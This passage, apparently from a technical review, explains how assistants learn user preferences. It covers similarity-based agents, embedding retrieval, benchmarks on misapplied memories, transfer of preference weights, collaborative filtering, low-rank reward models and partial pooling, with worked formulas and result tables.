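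3. It weights each feature by how well the value in the new situation has predicted her actions. If nearly all of João's messages end up in one folder, the sender gets a large weight when João writes. It gets a small weight for a colleague whose messages end up all over the place.
4. It adds up the weighted differences to get the distance between the new situation $x$ and each stored situation $s$:

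$$d(x,s) = \sum_f w_f(x_f)\,\delta_f(x_f, s_f)$$

5. It takes the closest few situations (five in the calendar agent) and scores each action that occurs among them. If $S_a$ is the set of those situations in which Ines took action $a$, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{s \in S_a} \frac{1}{d(x,s)}$$

6. It predicts the action with the highest score, calculates its confidence, and then suggests the action, carries it out or does nothing.

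Here $w_f$ is the weight of feature $f$, and $\delta_f$ is the distance between two of its values. The agent derives both from the user's actions, so it can learn to treat two very different senders as similar when filing. But it needs enough examples, because with 32 features and a handful of meetings, some features will match the user's actions by chance.

Suppose a new message arrives, and Ines filed two of the five most similar past messages and deleted the other three. The filed ones are at distances 0.5 and 1.0, and the deleted ones at 0.8, 1.0 and 2.0. The scores are

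$$\text{file: } \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{1.0} = 3.0 \qquad\qquad \text{delete: } \frac{1}{0.8} + \frac{1}{1.0} + \frac{1}{2.0} = 2.75$$

The agent predicts that she will file the message, although she deleted most of the similar ones, because the closest match counts for so much. Its confidence is

$$\left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{pred}}/n_{\text{pred}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right) \times \frac{n_{\text{total}}}{m}$$

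where $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the distance to the closest situation with the predicted action, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the closest one with a different action. $n_{\text{pred}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ count the situations of each kind among the $m$ closest, leaving out any beyond a cut-off distance, and $n_{\text{total}}$ is their sum. If all five messages are within the cut-off, the confidence is

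$$\left(1 - \frac{0.5/2}{0.8/3}\right) \times \frac{5}{5} = 0.0625$$

Kozierok and Maes define $n_{\text{other}}$ as the minimum of 1 and the number of such situations. They must mean that it is at least 1, because they also describe $n_{\text{total}}$ as the number of all close situations. Their literal wording would give a confidence of 0.41.

Small changes in the past cases make a big difference:

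| Distances of filed messages | Distances of deleted messages | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 | File | 0.06 |
| 0.5, 1.0 | 0.7, 1.0, 2.0 | File | 0 (the formula gives −0.07) |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 2.0 | File | 0.94 |

The agent compares its confidence with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the action. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it carries out the action without asking and lists it in a report. At a confidence of 0.06, the agent should stay silent, since any sensible tell-me threshold is higher. The user sets both thresholds separately for each action, so Ines could require more confidence for deleting a message than for filing it. An assistant could also derive the thresholds from the costs of mistakes and interruptions.

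Maes and Kozierok wanted to show users a chart of the agent's right and wrong predictions at each confidence level, because a confidence of 0.94 doesn't mean that the agent is right 94% of the time. The chart would let users see where to set the thresholds.

The agent can also show Ines the past messages behind a prediction, so she can spot a bad comparison. When the calendar agent was wrong, it asked the user whether it had misjudged the importance of a person or topic. If the user accepted an invitation the agent expected her to decline, and said the organiser was the reason, the agent raised that person's rating, which affected how it compared all later meetings with the same organiser.

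Kozierok and Maes tested the seven calendar agents on an invented research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferred meeting times, mostly based on people they knew, then wrote a series of meeting requests and the responses each person would choose. Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. One user's preferences were fairly complex but easier for her agent to learn, because she avoided weekly meetings and the agent therefore received many similar one-off requests. Twice during the test, the agents together proposed a time for the whole group that everyone could accept.

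The researchers chose both the features and the simulated responses, which made the test easier because the features probably covered most of what determined the responses. A real professor might decline a meeting because she has quarrelled with the organiser, which none of the 32 features would record. Maes and Kozierok had only just begun to test the calendar agent on people in their own office when they published *Learning Interface Agents*.

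### Similarity of wording

Language-model assistants often avoid hand-chosen features by comparing texts. The software converts the request and each stored memory into an embedding, and measures how closely the two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, point in the same direction:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Comparing embeddings works from the first day and for any topic. An assistant can match "somewhere to stay in Porto" with an old conversation about hotels, even though the two share no words. But the comparison uses only what the texts mean, not what the user did. If Ines asks which airline flies the longest direct route in the world, the stored preference "prefers direct flights" will score highly, though it is irrelevant to the answer.

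*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to help them sleep. Because the request is about audio, the assistant retrieves the user's preference for music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks.

A higher similarity threshold solves only part of the problem. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between users' questions and the memories that several systems retrieved for them. When a question was unrelated to the user's past conversations, the systems still retrieved many memories, but most had low similarity, so a threshold could remove them. *OP-Bench* also includes "baiting" questions, which seem related to something the user likes but aren't about the user. The memories retrieved for these had high similarity, averaging about 80% in one system, so a threshold strict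 enough to remove them would probably remove many useful memories too.

Sometimes the wording of a request and a stored preference can't show whether the preference applies. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains pairs of situations with the same stored preference and the same request. In one pair, the stored preference is for single-origin coffee made by hand, and the user wants advice on what to buy from a stall at a market. The preference should decide the order when the user's wristband has plenty of credit, but not when it has only enough for the self-serve urn.

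A program that looks only at the preference and the request cannot tell these cases apart. In a test, one such program recommended using the preference in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. A check for whether the preference was relevant returned yes for both situations in 98.6% of pairs. A separate check for whether the preference should be *applied* did much better, with a 62.7-point difference between the rates at which it used the preference in the two situations, where 100 would be perfect.

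### Preferences that carry over through shared features

A new kind of task may have no close match in the user's history. Ines has never booked a night train, but she has chosen between flights that differ in price, duration and departure time, and trains differ in the same ways. If the assistant has estimated how much weight she gives each feature, it can score train journeys with the same weights.

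Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, tested this idea with a robot that fetched parts for people building a model aeroplane. People prefer to do the steps in different orders, and the robot can save them time by predicting the next one. Demonstrating the whole assembly in advance would be tedious, so participants first did a shorter "canonical" task. The researchers described both tasks with the same features, such as the physical effort of a step or whether it used the same tool as the last one. The reward for being in situation $s$ is a weighted sum of its features:

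$$R(s) = w^{\top}\phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ lists the feature values and $w$ contains the person's weights. The robot learned $w$ from the short task by inverse reinforcement learning. It adjusted the weights until the sequences they predicted had, on average, the same feature totals as the sequence the person performed. It then used these weights for its first predictions in the real assembly.

Whenever a prediction was wrong, the robot updated the weights. By then it had seen only part of the assembly, so it filled in the remaining steps with its current predictions and fitted the weights to the whole sequence. If the person's action came more than three steps earlier or later than predicted, the robot treated this as a sign that a feature might be missing and asked the person to choose one from a list.

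Eighteen people took part in the main study. In a second study, with ten other people, the researchers left "keeping the same part" out of the robot's features and changed the rules so that more people would care about it.

| Study | Version of the robot's method | Steps predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Learned weights, updated during the task | 81.8% |
| Main | Random starting weights, updated during the task | 79.2% |
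| Main | Learned weights, never updated | 76.9% |
| Second | Updates weights and can add the missing feature | 84% |
| Second | Updates weights only | 71% |

Learning from the short task and updating brought modest gains of 2.6 and 4.9 points, respectively. The missing feature led to a 13-point drop, but in a study designed to make it matter. The main study lacked a different feature, the space a part takes up, which affected the order enough to trigger a question for only four of the 18 participants. The predictions reduced the time people spent waiting for the robot by about 5% but had no clear effect on the total time. Fourteen of the 18 still preferred the robot that predicted their next step to one that waited for instructions.

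Simulations suggest that transferring the wrong preferences does little harm as long as the robot keeps learning. When simulated users had opposite preferences in the two tasks, the robot did about as well with the transferred weights as with random ones. Without updates, its accuracy fell from 69% to 62%. Adding features after every error lowered accuracy, because some of the new features had nothing to do with what the users wanted.

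Nemlekar and colleagues designed the short task to contain the features that mattered in the long one, and participants rated the effort of each step themselves. Ines's assistant has a harder job because it would have to work out on its own what flights and night trains have in common. Flight bookings don't show how Ines feels about sharing a sleeping compartment, so the assistant should ask her about that instead of relying on the features it knows.

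Even when two tasks share a feature, it can matter more in one than in the other. Ines may gladly spend €60 of her employer's money to save an hour, but not €60 of her own. If the assistant's features don't include who pays, it will average her choices across work trips and holidays, and its estimate of what she will spend to save an hour will be too low for work trips and too high for holidays.

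### The scope of a preference

The scope of a preference is the range of situations in which it holds. A record of choices usually fits several scopes. If Ines has taken an aisle seat on ten work flights, she may want one only on work flights, on all flights, or on trains and in cinemas too. Seeing which seat she chooses on a single holiday flight would help narrow down the scope, but another ten work flights wouldn't settle it.

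If the assistant makes the scope too wide, it over-personalises, as with the rule in DoubleAgents that let any speaker present over Zoom. If it makes the scope too narrow, Ines has to explain on every new kind of trip what she has already shown on others. She is more likely to notice the first error because it produces a strange suggestion, while the second produces an ordinary one that could have been better. An assistant that learns from complaints may therefore end up with scopes that are too narrow.

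Users of Maes and Kozierok's mail agent could give it dummy messages as examples and leave fields blank to control how widely each example applied, since a blank field matched anything. The researchers had not decided how much weight to give these examples relative to the user's actual behavior. A written memory such as "prefers aisle seats" doesn't specify when it applies, so the language model has to infer this each time it uses the memory. Storing the evidence with the memory, such as "ten flights, all for work, all alone", would give the model some basis for that inference.

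A preference can also apply in part. In Feng and colleagues' test, RPEval, the assistant should ignore each preference, let it *support* the reply alongside more general suggestions, or let it *dominate* the reply, depending on the case. If Ines asks for ideas for a weekend away, her liking for jazz could add a concert to an otherwise general list.

### How often assistants apply the wrong preference

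RPEval compares language models with people on these judgements. The models saw a request and one stored preference, along with an instruction to judge whether the preference applied. The figures are the percentage of correct answers:

| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
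| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models' biggest weakness was using preferences they should have ignored. When there were several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, while no model did so more than 6% of the time. Feng and colleagues also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. Four models are too few to establish this, and Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest, was the worst at ignoring a single irrelevant preference.

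OP-Bench tests the memory systems that supply the preferences. Hu and colleagues wrote 1,700 questions for 20 users, based on long conversations from the existing LoCoMo dataset. They ran six language models without memory and with each of four memory systems. The overall score gives equal weight to avoiding irrelevant use of memories, flattery (such as agreeing with a user's false claims) and repetitive answers. Every memory system lowered this score, by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same model without memory.

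The table shows the scores for GPT-4o-mini, where higher is better. The last column shows results from a separate test of how well each system recalled facts from the conversations.

| Memory | Overall | Unrelated questions | Baiting questions | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 | not tested |
| Retrieved passages | 56.0 | 77.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 46.2 | 6.1 |
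| MEMOS | 41.9 | 42.7 | 36.6 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 56.8 |

Systems that summarise conversations and build up a picture of the user, such as MEMOS and MemU, often did worse than the simplest system, which only retrieves old passages. MEMOS recalled far more facts than simple retrieval, but the model using it also brought them up more often when it shouldn't have. A system with poor recall can have the same problem, since Mem0 did badly on both tests.

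A model without memory can't mention a user's hobbies when answering an unrelated question, so its near-perfect scores in those columns were guaranteed. The drop measures how much misuse memory adds, and an assistant could still be more useful with memory than without it despite that drop. Flattery and repetition also have causes other than misjudging task similarity, so the columns for unrelated and baiting questions are more relevant here.

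PairPref gives the cleanest evidence because only the situation changes within each of its 1,227 pairs, which are built around 45 preferences. The situations differ in details such as who else is present, who the purchase is for, and how much time or money the user has. Models chose between four prepared replies in one test and wrote their own in the other. To succeed on a pair, a model had to use the preference in the situation where it applied and set it aside in the other. Written replies also had to suit each situation.

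These four of the eight models include the best and worst on each measure:

| Model | Chose correctly in both situations | Wrote a suitable reply in both | Used the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The models were much better at recognising a suitable reply than at writing one. In the market stall example, Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the ordinary coffee when the user could afford nothing else. But when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

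The test may make the written replies look worse than they are. Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which a reply offered one option that followed the preference and one that didn't, without choosing between them. At the stall, such a reply could be good advice. Another language model judged the replies, and it counted even implicit reliance on a preference as using it. Two people checked 200 pairs and agreed almost completely on when the preference applied, but they saw revised versions, not the ones the models received. Still, correcting for all this seems unlikely to turn 18% into a good score.

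The memories themselves cause much of the problem. When the preference should not apply, models still relied on it heavily, scoring between 65 and 84 on a scale where 100 means that every reply used it openly. Without the memories, they scored between 8 and 16. Hu and colleagues found that models gave memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after allowing for length. Attention is the set of weights a model uses to draw on different parts of its input. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a gift for a cat, but an irrelevant preference made words like "reunion" and "lively" more probable, which pushed the reply towards a party-like style and away from what the user wanted.

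### Remedies and their costs

Giving an agent fewer memories helps only if the remaining ones should apply to the present task. In AdaptArena, agents did better when given only the relevant preference than when given the full profile. But when Lu and colleagues cut the list from 16 memories to the five most closely related, four of the five models they tested misused the preference more often. The misused preference was on topic, so it stayed on the list.

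Stricter instructions help somewhat. When Lu and colleagues told models that a preference can be true without being applicable, Claude Opus 5 chose the preference-based reply in the wrong situation 3.6% of the time, down from 11.5%. But seven of the eight models also used the preference less often when it did apply. In written replies, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, but it still used the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs.

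Hu and colleagues tested five ways of processing memories after retrieval, such as condensing them or asking the model to check their relevance. The most effective methods raised scores on OP-Bench by up to 20.0%, but lowered the recall of facts by up to 8.5%. Methods that left recall intact raised scores by at most 6.7%. The recall test covers facts from past conversations, so it only roughly measures the useful personalisation that users would lose.

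Feng and colleagues took a different approach with RP-Reasoner, which asks what the user would have written if she had wanted her preference to count. It estimates the probability of each possible intention $i$ given the request $q$ and the memories $m$:

$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

A language model can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner ranks the intentions instead. Suppose Ines asks for a hotel for her sister's wedding, and the assistant knows that she usually stays with one business chain. For each intention, the model imagines the request Ines would have written and compares it with the real one. It then ranks the intentions again by how plausible they are given what it knows about her, and adds the two ranks. The rankings might look like this:

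| Possible intention | Fit with her request | Plausibility given her past | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only hotels from her usual chain | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A range of hotels, including her usual chain | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Hotels near the wedding, whatever the chain | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The intention with the lowest sum wins, so the assistant suggests a range of hotels. But ranks discard the size of the differences. If Ines had written "somewhere nothing like my work trips", the third intention would fit far better than the others, but it would still rank first by only one place and lose.

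In RPEval's tests with several preferences, RP-Reasoner judged individual preferences correctly about 35% more often, in relative terms, than the best alternative. It reduced the severity of errors by 26% and ignored useful preferences only slightly more often. It also resolved about 80% of the failures collected from a commercial assistant. On those cases, it lowered the average severity from 1.9 to 1.1 out of 5, while a simple reminder to judge relevance raised it to 3.3. Because this test included only failures, it doesn't measure how many good replies a method would spoil.

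The gap between choosing and writing in PairPref suggests another remedy, which Lu and colleagues did not test. The assistant could draft one reply that follows the preference and one that ignores it, then choose between them. For Ines's holiday, it would compare a hotel from her usual chain with one it picked as if it knew nothing about her. This would take more computing, and even Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations only two times out of three.

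## User similarity: learning from other people's choices

Ines has never taken a night train, but other travellers have. Her assistant could use their choices to predict hers once it has worked out which of them are similar enough to her.

The obvious measure is how often two people have made the same choice. Raw agreement can mislead, though. If 90% of travellers' bookings are direct flights, two strangers will agree 82% of the time by chance, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Only agreement beyond that counts as evidence of similarity. A standard correction is

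$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two travellers who agree on 91% of bookings would score 0.5, halfway between strangers and travellers who always agree. The score also depends on the kind of choice, because a colleague who books the same hotels as Ines may handle email completely differently.

Demographics such as age or nationality help predict a user's choices only to the extent that people in the same group choose alike. Ines may share her age, city and employer with someone who loves 6 a.m. flights, yet agree on nearly every booking with a retired teacher in another country. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) objects to sorting users into predefined groups because this can miss differences within each group.

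### Agents that consulted other agents

Maes and Kozierok's mail agents predicted how a user would handle a message based on how she had handled similar ones, so a new agent had no basis for predictions. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994) let such an agent ask other users' agents what their users would do with the message. Each agent that replied sent a prediction and its confidence level.

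The new agent learned which peers to trust by comparing these predictions with what its own user did. It kept a trust value between 0 and 1 for each peer in each class of situation, since a peer might predict well for mailing lists but badly for everything else. Trust rose after a correct prediction and fell after a wrong one, and it changed more when the peer had been more confident. If the change were a tenth of the peer's confidence, for example, a wrong prediction with confidence 0.9 would lower a trust of 0.5 to 0.41, while one with confidence 0.2 would lower it only to 0.48.

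When peers disagreed, the agent multiplied each one's confidence by its trust in that peer and added up the results for each action. Suppose Ines's agent asks three peers about a newsletter:

| Peer | Trust | Confidence | Prediction | Trust × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| João's agent | 0.8 | 0.5 | File | 0.40 |
| Marta's agent | 0.3 | 0.9 | Delete | 0.27 |
| Tom's agent | 0.3 | 0.6 | Delete | 0.18 |

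"Delete" wins by 0.45 to 0.40. The agent then assigns the winning action the confidence of the most confident peer that recommended it, here 0.9, without adjusting for trust. Ines's agent could therefore delete the newsletter without asking her, largely on the advice of a peer it hardly trusts. Lashkari and colleagues were already looking for better ways to combine trust and confidence.

An agent could also look for good peers before it needed them, by asking untested agents about old messages where it already knew what its user had done. This measured user similarity directly from choices, but it required some history, so a new agent had to start with random peers or ones its user suggested.

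*Collaborative Interface Agents* tested collaboration between agents on the real mail of two graduate students over three days, about 100 messages each. On its own, the new student's agent needed about 40 examples before it consistently made suggestions. When it could consult the other student's experienced agent, it made accurate predictions with high confidence as soon as it was switched on.

This test covered only one pair of students, who were in the same research group and both filed messages from the same music mailing list for later. The graphs also show the agent's confidence, not how often it was right. Messages addressed to the students personally would have been a harder test, because one student deleted them after reading and the other filed them in folders. The new agent would have had to learn to distrust its peer on those messages, but the paper omits results on how trust developed,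 for lack of space.

### From neighbours to shared directions

Collaborative filtering, the usual name for learning one person's tastes from many people's choices, needs no conversation between agents. A central program holds everyone's ratings and compares them. In the neighbour-based version, it predicts user $u$'s rating of item $i$ from the users $v$ most similar to her:

$$\hat r_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_v s(u,v)\,(r_{v,i} - \bar r_v)}{\sum_v |s(u,v)|}$$

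Here $s(u,v)$ is the similarity of the two users and $\bar r_v$ is the average rating that $v$ gives. Subtracting the average matters because some people give everything five stars. Suppose Ines rates her trips 3.5 on average. João, with similarity 0.8, rated the night train 2 points below his own average, and Marta, with similarity 0.4, rated it 1 point above hers. The prediction for Ines is

$$3.5 + \frac{0.8 \times (-2) + 0.4 \times 1}{0.8 + 0.4} = 2.5$$

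so the assistant should probably look for a flight.

The method works poorly when users have few items in common. Two people who have both rated only two trips can look like perfect matches by chance. One remedy is to multiply their similarity by $n/(n+10)$, where $n$ is the number of shared items. With two shared trips, this cuts the similarity to a sixth. *CoPL* (2025) instead links users and responses in a graph, so it can use one user's preferences to learn about another even if they share no responses, as long as a third user shares some with each. It represents a new user by combining the representations of existing users with similar preferences.

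An assistant that writes text has a worse version of this problem, because almost every reply it produces is new. Nobody else has rated the email it just drafted for Ines. Low-rank models get round this by describing replies with a few shared scores and each user with a few weights. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, starts from a table $\mathbf{P}$ with a row for each user and a column for each possible reply, and assumes that it is the product of two much smaller tables:

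$$\mathbf{P} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{R}, \qquad \mathbf{p}_i = \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{R}$$

$\mathbf{R}$ contains $B$ scores for every reply, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ contains user $i$'s $B$ weights. Since nobody can list every possible reply, LoRe calculates the scores from the text. A pretrained reward model turns request $x$ and reply $y$ into an embedding $\mathbf{e}(x,y)$ of 4,096 numbers, and a learned matrix $\mathbf{A}$ reduces these to $B$ scores:

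$$\mathbf{R}_\phi(x,y) = \mathbf{A}\,\mathbf{e}(x,y)$$

Each row of $\mathbf{A}$ is a direction in embedding space along which replies can score high or low. With eight shared directions, Ines needs only eight weights, instead of the 4,096 that a separate model of this kind would need.

Suppose there are only two directions, brevity and completeness, and Ines's weights for them are 0.75 and 0.25. A short reply scores 2 for brevity and 0 for completeness, and a thorough one scores 0 and 2. Her reward is 1.5 for the short reply and 0.5 for the thorough one, and under the logit model a gap of 1 means she would choose the short one 73% of the time. Real directions seldom have such clear meanings. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) presents PReF, a method with the same structure, and notes that many different sets of directions and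 weights give exactly the same predictions.

LoRe learns the directions and the weights of all its existing users together. User $i$ has made $n_i$ comparisons, each between two replies to the same request. For comparison $k$, the list $\mathbf{d}_{ik}$ contains the $B$ differences in score between the reply she chose and the one she rejected, so $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_{ik}$ is the gap in her reward. Training minimises

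$$\sum_i \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} \log\big(1+e^{-\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_{ik}}\big)$$

This sum, called the loss, is small when the model gives the chosen replies much higher rewards. If Ines then joins as a new user, LoRe does the following:

1. It collects a few comparisons from her, each with two replies to the same request.
2. It calculates the $B$ scores of each reply, leaving the shared directions as they are.
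3. It finds the weights that make her choices most probable. They must be zero or more and add up to 1:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{w}} \sum_k \log\big(1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_{\text{new},k}}\big)$$

4. It uses these weights to score new replies for her, and an assistant can send the one with the highest score.

The third step can produce extreme results from only a few choices. If Ines picks the short reply in each of her first five comparisons, the best fit puts all her weight on brevity and none on completeness. The formula doesn't account for how rare it is for someone to care only about brevity.

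### Partial pooling

Partial pooling fixes this by mixing a user's own record with the population's, and leaning more on her own as it grows. Suppose the assistant sometimes offers to upgrade a seat, and users accept 20% of these offers on average. It can describe what it expects of a new user with a Beta(2, 8) distribution, which has an average of 20% and counts as much as ten offers already observed, two accepted and eight declined. After Ines accepts $k$ of $n$ offers, the estimate is

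$$\frac{2+k}{10+n} = \frac{n}{n+10}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{10}{n+10}\cdot 0.20$$

| Offers Ines accepted | Her own rate | Weight on her own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None made yet | – | 0% | 20% |
| 3 of 4 | 75% | 29% | 36% |
| 30 of 40 | 75% | 80% | 64% |
| 300 of 400 | 75% | 98% | 74% |

If she accepts three of four offers, that could easily be luck, so the assistant should still expect her to decline most offers. Luck is an unlikely explanation if she accepts thirty of forty.

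The right amount of pooling depends on how much people differ. If users were much more alike, Beta(20, 80) would describe them better. It has the same average but counts as much as 100 offers, so if a user accepted 30 of 40 offers, the estimate would still be only 36%.

The distribution of acceptance rates across users matters too. Suppose a fifth of users accept 95% of offers and everyone else accepts about 1%. The average is still 20%, but after Ines accepts a single offer, the assistant should be 95% sure that she belongs to the first group and put the probability that she accepts the next offer at 90%. With a Beta(2, 8) prior, it would put that probability at 27%. An assistant that knows only the population's average can therefore be far too slow to recognise someone with a minority taste.

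### When personal weights add nothing

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, published in November, applied a form of partial pooling to low-rank models. They split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares, $\bar w$, and a personal deviation, $\delta_u$:

$$r_u(x,y) = \mathbf{e}(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u)$$

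$V$ contains the shared directions. Training penalises large deviations $\delta_u$, so the model treats a user as different from the population only if her choices justify it. Unlike LoRe's weights, the deviations can be negative, so one user can dislike what another likes. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero shows how much the personal part contributes to predictions.

They tested this on two datasets of real people's judgements about chatbot replies. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, and many of their questions concern values. The researchers used data from 1,029 of these people. Community Alignment is a study of 15,000 people in five countries, and the researchers used 200 of its English-speaking users, who made a median of 225 comparisons each.

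On Community Alignment, the full model predicted which reply a user preferred about 3 percentage points more often than the pretrained reward model, which was correct 64.0% of the time. All of that gain came from the shared direction. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 points, less than the variation between runs (0.19 points). Removing the penalty on deviations didn't help, and restricting the analysis to the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or the 37 with at least 250, didn't either. On both datasets, a user's own direction predicted her choices no better than another randomly chosen user's direction.

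New users did no better. The researchers fitted the model to 140 Community Alignment users, then adapted it to the other 60 with a small number of comparisons from each:

| Comparisons per new user | Shared direction only | After adapting to the user | Change in points (± spread over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
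| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The drop of 0.012 with five comparisons is about as large as its spread, so it may be due to chance. But adapting did not help at any of the four sizes.

Eldagla and colleagues also tested their method on data with planted preferences, because it may have found nothing simply because it was bad at detecting differences. They first invented 60 users with different tastes, designed so that one shared direction would be nearly useless. The shared direction predicted 52% of choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91%. They then took PRISM's real replies and changed the data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences. With only 15 comparisons per user, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can evidently detect strong, simple differences between people, though it matched only about half of the invented users to their own direction.

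The same paper also undermines earlier evidence for personal weights. The software released with LoRe stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model. The LoRe team told Eldagla and colleagues that the bug had affected the accuracies in the LoRe paper, so those figures no longer support the method.

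### Results that point the other way

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, April 2026) did find a gain. Its method, VRF, represents each user as a probability distribution, which is wide if the user has made few choices or conflicting ones. VRF compares this distribution with a set of shared preference patterns and derives the user's weights from the match.

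It is also more cautious in its predictions. Suppose Ines's weight is split equally between two patterns, one of which favours a reply by 4 points while the other is indifferent. The average gap is $\mu = 2$, and an ordinary logit model would give that reply an 88% chance. VRF also takes into account the variance of the gaps, $\sigma^2 = 4$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma^2/8}}$$

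This lowers the chance to 78%, since the two patterns disagree. During training, such cases have less influence on the model.

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on PRISM and on judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. These are percentages of preferences predicted correctly, averaged over existing and new users:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model for everyone | 60.1 | 60.9 |
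| LoRe, run again by Lee and colleagues | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| VRF | 61.8 | 62.9 |
| VRF with the ordinary loss | 58.2 | 61.1 |

VRF beat the shared model by 1.7 points on PRISM. Without its cautious loss, it did worse than the shared model, so personal weights alone don't explain the gain. The loss could also have produced better shared patterns, which would help all users. Giving all users the same average weights after training, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would show how much of the gain comes from personal weights.

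Other gains on recorded judgements are of similar size. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's weights separately for each user, but required the adjustments to have a common component. Their method correctly predicted 74.65% of preferences on Reddit summaries, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) split 21 annotators into two groups by their estimated preferences and trained a model for each group. The two models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a shared model. Guessing would score 50%.

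In two experiments, people judged replies written for them. Shenfeld and colleagues had 28 volunteers compare 15 pairs of replies, and used the answers to estimate each volunteer's weights. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred personalised replies to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on invented users to read a few of a person's choices and write replies that suit that person. Fifty real people preferred its replies 68% of the time over the untrained model's, and 72% of the time over those of a model trained to imitate replies from the same data.

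These effects are much bigger than a point or two of accuracy, but they measure how often people prefer the personalised assistant to an ordinary one. GPT-4o had already learned to please people in general, but neither experiment included a model that had learned one shared taste from the same preference data as the personalised model. If most volunteers like shorter answers, for instance, a method that shortens everyone's answers will win without learning anything about individuals. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest that this matters, since ordinary preference training, with one taste for all users, beat the untrained model 72% of the time, and personalisation raised this to 83%. The experiments show that people can prefer a personalised assistant to an ordinary one, but they don't show that learning from similar users, or even from people's own choices, is the reason.

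### Three explanations

People's preferences may differ less consistently than their recorded disagreements suggest. Two people may pick different replies because one was tired or because the replies were equally good, and either might choose differently next week. The random-user comparison fits this explanation well. Researchers could test it by showing people the same pairs of replies again a few weeks later. If their choices often change, no personal model will predict those choices much better than a shared one.

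A lack of data is less convincing as a general explanation. Community Alignment users had hundreds of comparisons each, and 15 per user were enough to find the planted preferences in PRISM. But the planted preferences were strong and split users into two groups with opposite preferences. Weaker preferences that no other user shares would take far more data to find.

The models may also be unable to represent some of the differences between users. Eldagla and colleagues used embeddings from a reward model trained on general preferences, which may have discarded details that only some people care about. Lee and colleagues retrained the language model that produces their scores, which might be one reason they found a gain. Both methods give each user a single set of weights for all requests, so, like UPSHIFT, they can miss stable preferences that depend on the task.

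The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and more than one probably is. It does make it unlikely that chatbot users have large, simple differences in taste that earlier models missed. It is much weaker evidence about users of a travel assistant, because people judging two answers to a factual question have good reasons to agree, while nobody has a reason to prefer an aisle seat because others do. Other people's choices can predict a person's next decision better than no record at all, as the trading records in BehaviorBench showed.

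### An assistant trained on invented people

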